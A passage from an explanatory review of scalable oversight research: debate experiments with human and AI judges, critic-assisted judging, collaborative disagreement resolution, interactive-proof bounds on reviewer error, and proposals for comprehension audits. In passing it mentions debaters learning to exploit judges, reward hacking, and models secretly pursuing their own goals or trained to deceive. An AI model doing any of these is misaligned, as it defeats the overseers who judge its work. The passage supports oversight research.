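2. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. In later rounds, each reads the earlier arguments and replies to them.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

When developers use debate for training, the debater that the judge chooses gets the reward. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A debater defending a false proof has to make every step look sound, while its opponent needs to expose only one bad step. The opponent can narrow the dispute from the whole proof to one step, then to a single sign in that step, until the judge can settle it.

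The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles ordinary use of a chatbot, where nobody argues the other side.

### Debate with human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. In the basic experiment, each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater wrote three turns of up to 100 words.

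| What people did | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | No |
| Voted in groups, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

The figures for voting come from combining the answers of people in the debate and discussion experiments.

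The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because people started below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 at first and 53 after debate. With so few people, the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be from 47% to 67%, so the judges may have been no better than guessing. An unusually low first score also tends to rise on a second try, even without debate. But the similar rise among people who read a debate before a discussion makes a real benefit more likely.

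The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker still. People who read a debate ended about nine points higher than those who questioned a consultant, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related subtopics. For example, a person who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might then get a question about an accident in 2000. But the increase on these questions was not statistically significant. The researchers point out that people did about as well on them as those who answered the question under debate, but the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction. It is still unknown whether reading debates produces the kind of transfer expected from practice.

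People's judgements after reading a debate were more accurate when they were more confident. Across those who read alone and those who read before a group discussion, 61% of judgements were correct, rising to 75% among the most confident 28% of judgements. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the AI judges started out much more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve. When instructed to hold a true or a false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60%, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. The study therefore gives little support for replacing human judges with weaker AI models.

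All of these debates used existing models and did not train the debaters to win. Training could make debaters better at exposing errors, but it could also teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as models do with a fixed verifier. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge and another in which training with debate reduced reward hacking.

### When a critic helps the judge

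Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which neither debater has to defend an assigned answer. A strong model proposes a solution to a problem and argues for it. A critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with solutions that a program can check. The score, macro-F1, averages separate F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

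| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before, so the critic made them better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter.

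Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of merely summarising it. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two, it isn't possible to tell from this study which condition matters more.

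Training might make judges more willing to check a critic's claims. If a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, a good judge traces what the program does with one. A practice environment could teach people to do this by mixing sound criticisms with false ones. Elasky and colleagues tested only AI judges, so it is a guess that human judges need the same habit, but a plausible one because people often over-rely on a machine's verdict.

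Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One critique provided most of the benefit, so in work like this a full debate may not be worth the extra effort compared with the kind of written critique described in the previous section.

### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace the contest with a joint search for the answer. The method starts with two models that have given different answers to the same question:

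1. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement.
2. Each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's, and writes a new argument.
3. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

On three sets of expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Exactly one of the two models was right at first on every question used, so picking a model at random would have been right about half the time, roughly the same as judging with standard debate.

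If the judge always accepts an answer on which the models agree, the judge's accuracy with the collaborative method is roughly

accuracy = P(models agree on the right answer) + P(models still disagree) × q

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. In a debate the models never agree, so accuracy is simply q.

Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20%, and still disagree in the other 30%. A weak judge with q = 55% would be right 66.5% of the time with the collaborative method and 55% with debate. If training raised q to 80%, the same judge would be right 74% of the time with the collaborative method and 80% with debate. Debate is more accurate once q passes about 71%, because a skilled judge can overrule a model that would have persuaded the other to accept a wrong answer. The best oversight method can therefore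 depend on how well the judge has been trained.

The comparison also depends on the models being honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that both methods are vulnerable if they don't. Debate's supporters hope it will work even when one side is lying, so a test with honest models leaves out much of the reason for using it. The test also leaves out questions that both models get wrong in the same way. In ordinary use, the judge would see the models agree on these questions, and nobody would know that the shared answer was wrong.

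### Where skill enters the mathematics

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calculates how reliable a person can be when questioning an AI system about a claim. An interactive proof is a procedure from computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. The paper drops the classical theory's assumption that the verifier never makes a mistake in carrying out a check.

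In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions. In each round, the organiser picks one at random and compares the relevant entries with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after a set number of passed checks.

The calculation uses three figures for each check:

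- q is the most often that a false claim can pass the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the least often that the person carries out the check correctly, so the person's error rate is at most 1 − c.
- a is the least often that an honest AI system gives an adequate answer to the person's question.

A false claim then passes a check with a probability of at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

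and a true claim passes with a probability of at least a × c. To get the limits for a whole review, one multiplies these figures over all the rounds.

The table shows the effect of cutting a person's error rate from 10% to 5%, assuming that the AI system always answers adequately and that a check done correctly exposes a false claim half the time.

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most (10% error rate) | False claim accepted, at most (5% error rate) | True claim accepted, at least (10% error rate) | True claim accepted, at least (5% error rate) |
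|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52.5% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 14.5% | 72.9% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 59.0% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.16% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

Here training mainly helps the person reject good work less often. After five checks, the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims rises from 59% to 77%, while the limit on false acceptance falls by only one percentage point. Skill matters much more for catching errors when a correctly done check always exposes a false claim. Halving the error rate then halves the limit on false acceptance for each round, so the limit over three rounds falls to an eighth, from 0.1% to 0.0125%.

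Skill helps little when each check is unlikely to find an error. If a schedule has 100 requirements and violates only one, checking one at random finds the conflict 1% of the time. A person with a 10% error rate would need 332 passed checks to bring the limit on false acceptance down to 5%, and a person who never made a mistake would still need 299.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the figures for each round without assuming that mistakes in different rounds are independent. Each round's figures must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, even if the person is tired or the AI system has presented its evidence confusingly. An average error rate from a practice environment doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a reviewer misunderstands one claim in ten and wrongly passes every check on it, but makes no mistakes on other claims. The average error rate is 10%, but with the check that always exposes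 a false claim, three rounds would let through 10% of false claims instead of 0.1%.

The analysis also shows when splitting a review into small checks is worthwhile. In one example, a person has to verify the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), accepting at most 5% of false claims and rejecting at most 10% of true ones. Under the researchers' assumptions about effort and difficulty, redoing the whole multiplication could let through up to 6.2% of false claims, while five smaller random checks with the same total effort meet both targets. Redoing the full multiplication would also meet both targets if it were half as demanding. Greater expertise can also remove the advantage of splitting the work, so training reviewers and splitting their work are partly substitutes.

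Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, though without the fixed checks that the theory requires. They tested no human reviewers. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On harder questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to ask useful questions, which would fit the idea that using an oversight method still takes some minimum skill.

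### Artificial worlds with a known truth

Sandwiching works only on problems that experts can already solve, so it can't directly show what will happen on problems too hard for them. Mathematical analysis can cover problems of any size, but its assumptions are hard to check in practice. In 2026 some researchers proposed a third approach, synthetic scalable oversight, which trains very small models in artificial worlds where the researchers set the truth in advance.

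The researchers' first worlds imitate mathematics. Each world is a network of theorems, some true and some false, with links that show how much a proof of one would help prove another. The models can't see the whole network. They try to prove theorems, propose new ones and share results. Reinforcement learning trains them under different reward systems. The models have fewer than 10,000 parameters and don't use language, so the researchers could complete dozens of training runs in minutes. An automatic search over about 4,000 reward systems found one under which the models solved the target theorems more efficiently than they did under the systems designed by hand.

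A world for testing debate, so far only proposed, would contain claims instead of theorems, with links showing how the judge thinks one claim bears on another. Two models would take turns revealing claims, and the judge would decide using only those. The researchers would then compare the verdict with the one the judge would reach after seeing every claim. By enlarging the network of claims, they could look for debate rules that work on small problems but fail on big ones.

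A method's failure in an artificial world would be a useful warning, but success would be weaker evidence, because the method might work only in worlds with a certain structure. Debate, for example, could do well where related arguments cluster and badly where they don't, and nobody has measured how real arguments are linked. Existing libraries of mathematics are a biased guide to those links because they leave out useless theorems and duplicate proofs. The proposed test is whether debate methods rank in the same order in artificial worlds as they do in experiments in ordinary language.

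The proposed debate world also defines the truth as whatever the judge would conclude with full information. It can therefore show the effect of hiding arguments from a judge, but not of having a judge who would be wrong even after hearing them all. Training matters most for such judges, and researchers could study them by defining the truth independently of the judge's conclusions and varying the judges' skill.

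### Research that is hard for anyone to judge

Breaking a question into smaller ones helps only if someone can answer the smaller ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this requirement is a serious problem for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether their successors are safe, and people or agents combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk.

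Some of this work has no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. For example, researchers might train a small model to deceive its users and then find a way to detect the deception. Someone then has to decide how much that result shows about a larger model that nobody trained to deceive. A debate could narrow the discussion to that question, but experts might still disagree about the answer.

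Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training judges will be enough, because they think human judgement has fundamental limits. They also expect AI research to contain errors that are unusually hard to spot. Training AI systems on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, and the systems may also make mistakes that no person would. A reviewer who has practised only on human errors could be poorly prepared for either kind of mistake.

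Neither decomposition nor training has to make judgement perfect to be useful. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition helps whenever the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but they say it is unknown how often this is true in alignment research. They suggest measuring it with tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching, or with finished research that the AI system has not seen. Trainees could also practise on finished research by predicting whether a method would work on a larger model, then seeing the actual result. This would give them feedback on a judgement that people rarely get to test, but it couldn't cover the most dangerous cases, since nobody can safely release a harmful model to test a prediction.

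Combining evidence from several papers is a separate difficulty. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, starting from a 50% chance. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The risk is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even though no paper misreported its results. Correlated errors between checkers also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

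Debate doesn't solve this, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because it treats a claim as a chain of deductions rather than a set of related probabilities. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on the same assumptions. Reviewers could also practise looking for shared assumptions. The diagrams and practice would help only with dependencies that someone can recognise.

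### Testing whether people understand the research

People can also lose track of research they could understand, simply because there is too much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that this will happen well before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand. It proposes that independent auditors inside AI companies regularly test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it.

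An auditor picks an experiment or a change to a system, studies it, then questions the team in a meeting that resembles a thesis defence. The team can use AI tools to find and display its work but not to analyse it or produce answers. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain what the team did and why. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a model beyond what the field understands. If the team fails, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

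A small random sample can reveal a widespread problem, as it can with work that a verifier has accepted. If 25% of the research would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every failure.

One objection is that understanding work is different from verifying it. A team can explain a flawed experiment fluently because it believes the flawed part is correct. People can also verify some claims without understanding how anyone reached them, for example by checking a proof in Lean or using the random checks that Zhang and colleagues describe. An audit that blocked such work would delay it without making the result more certain.

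The reply is that most AI research has no such check, so a company depends on the judgement of the people who approve it. If they don't understand what they are approving, their approval is weak evidence that the work is sound. The audits would also give companies a definite reason to stop development. The proposal's researchers know of no published safety regime that requires evidence of human understanding before development can continue. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production.

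Their data show that human review has declined, but they don't show that audits would improve it. A company could test this by planting errors in copies of its research and comparing teams that had passed an audit with teams that had failed. If the teams that passed caught no more errors than the teams that failed, the audits would be measuring how well people explain their work rather than how well they check it.
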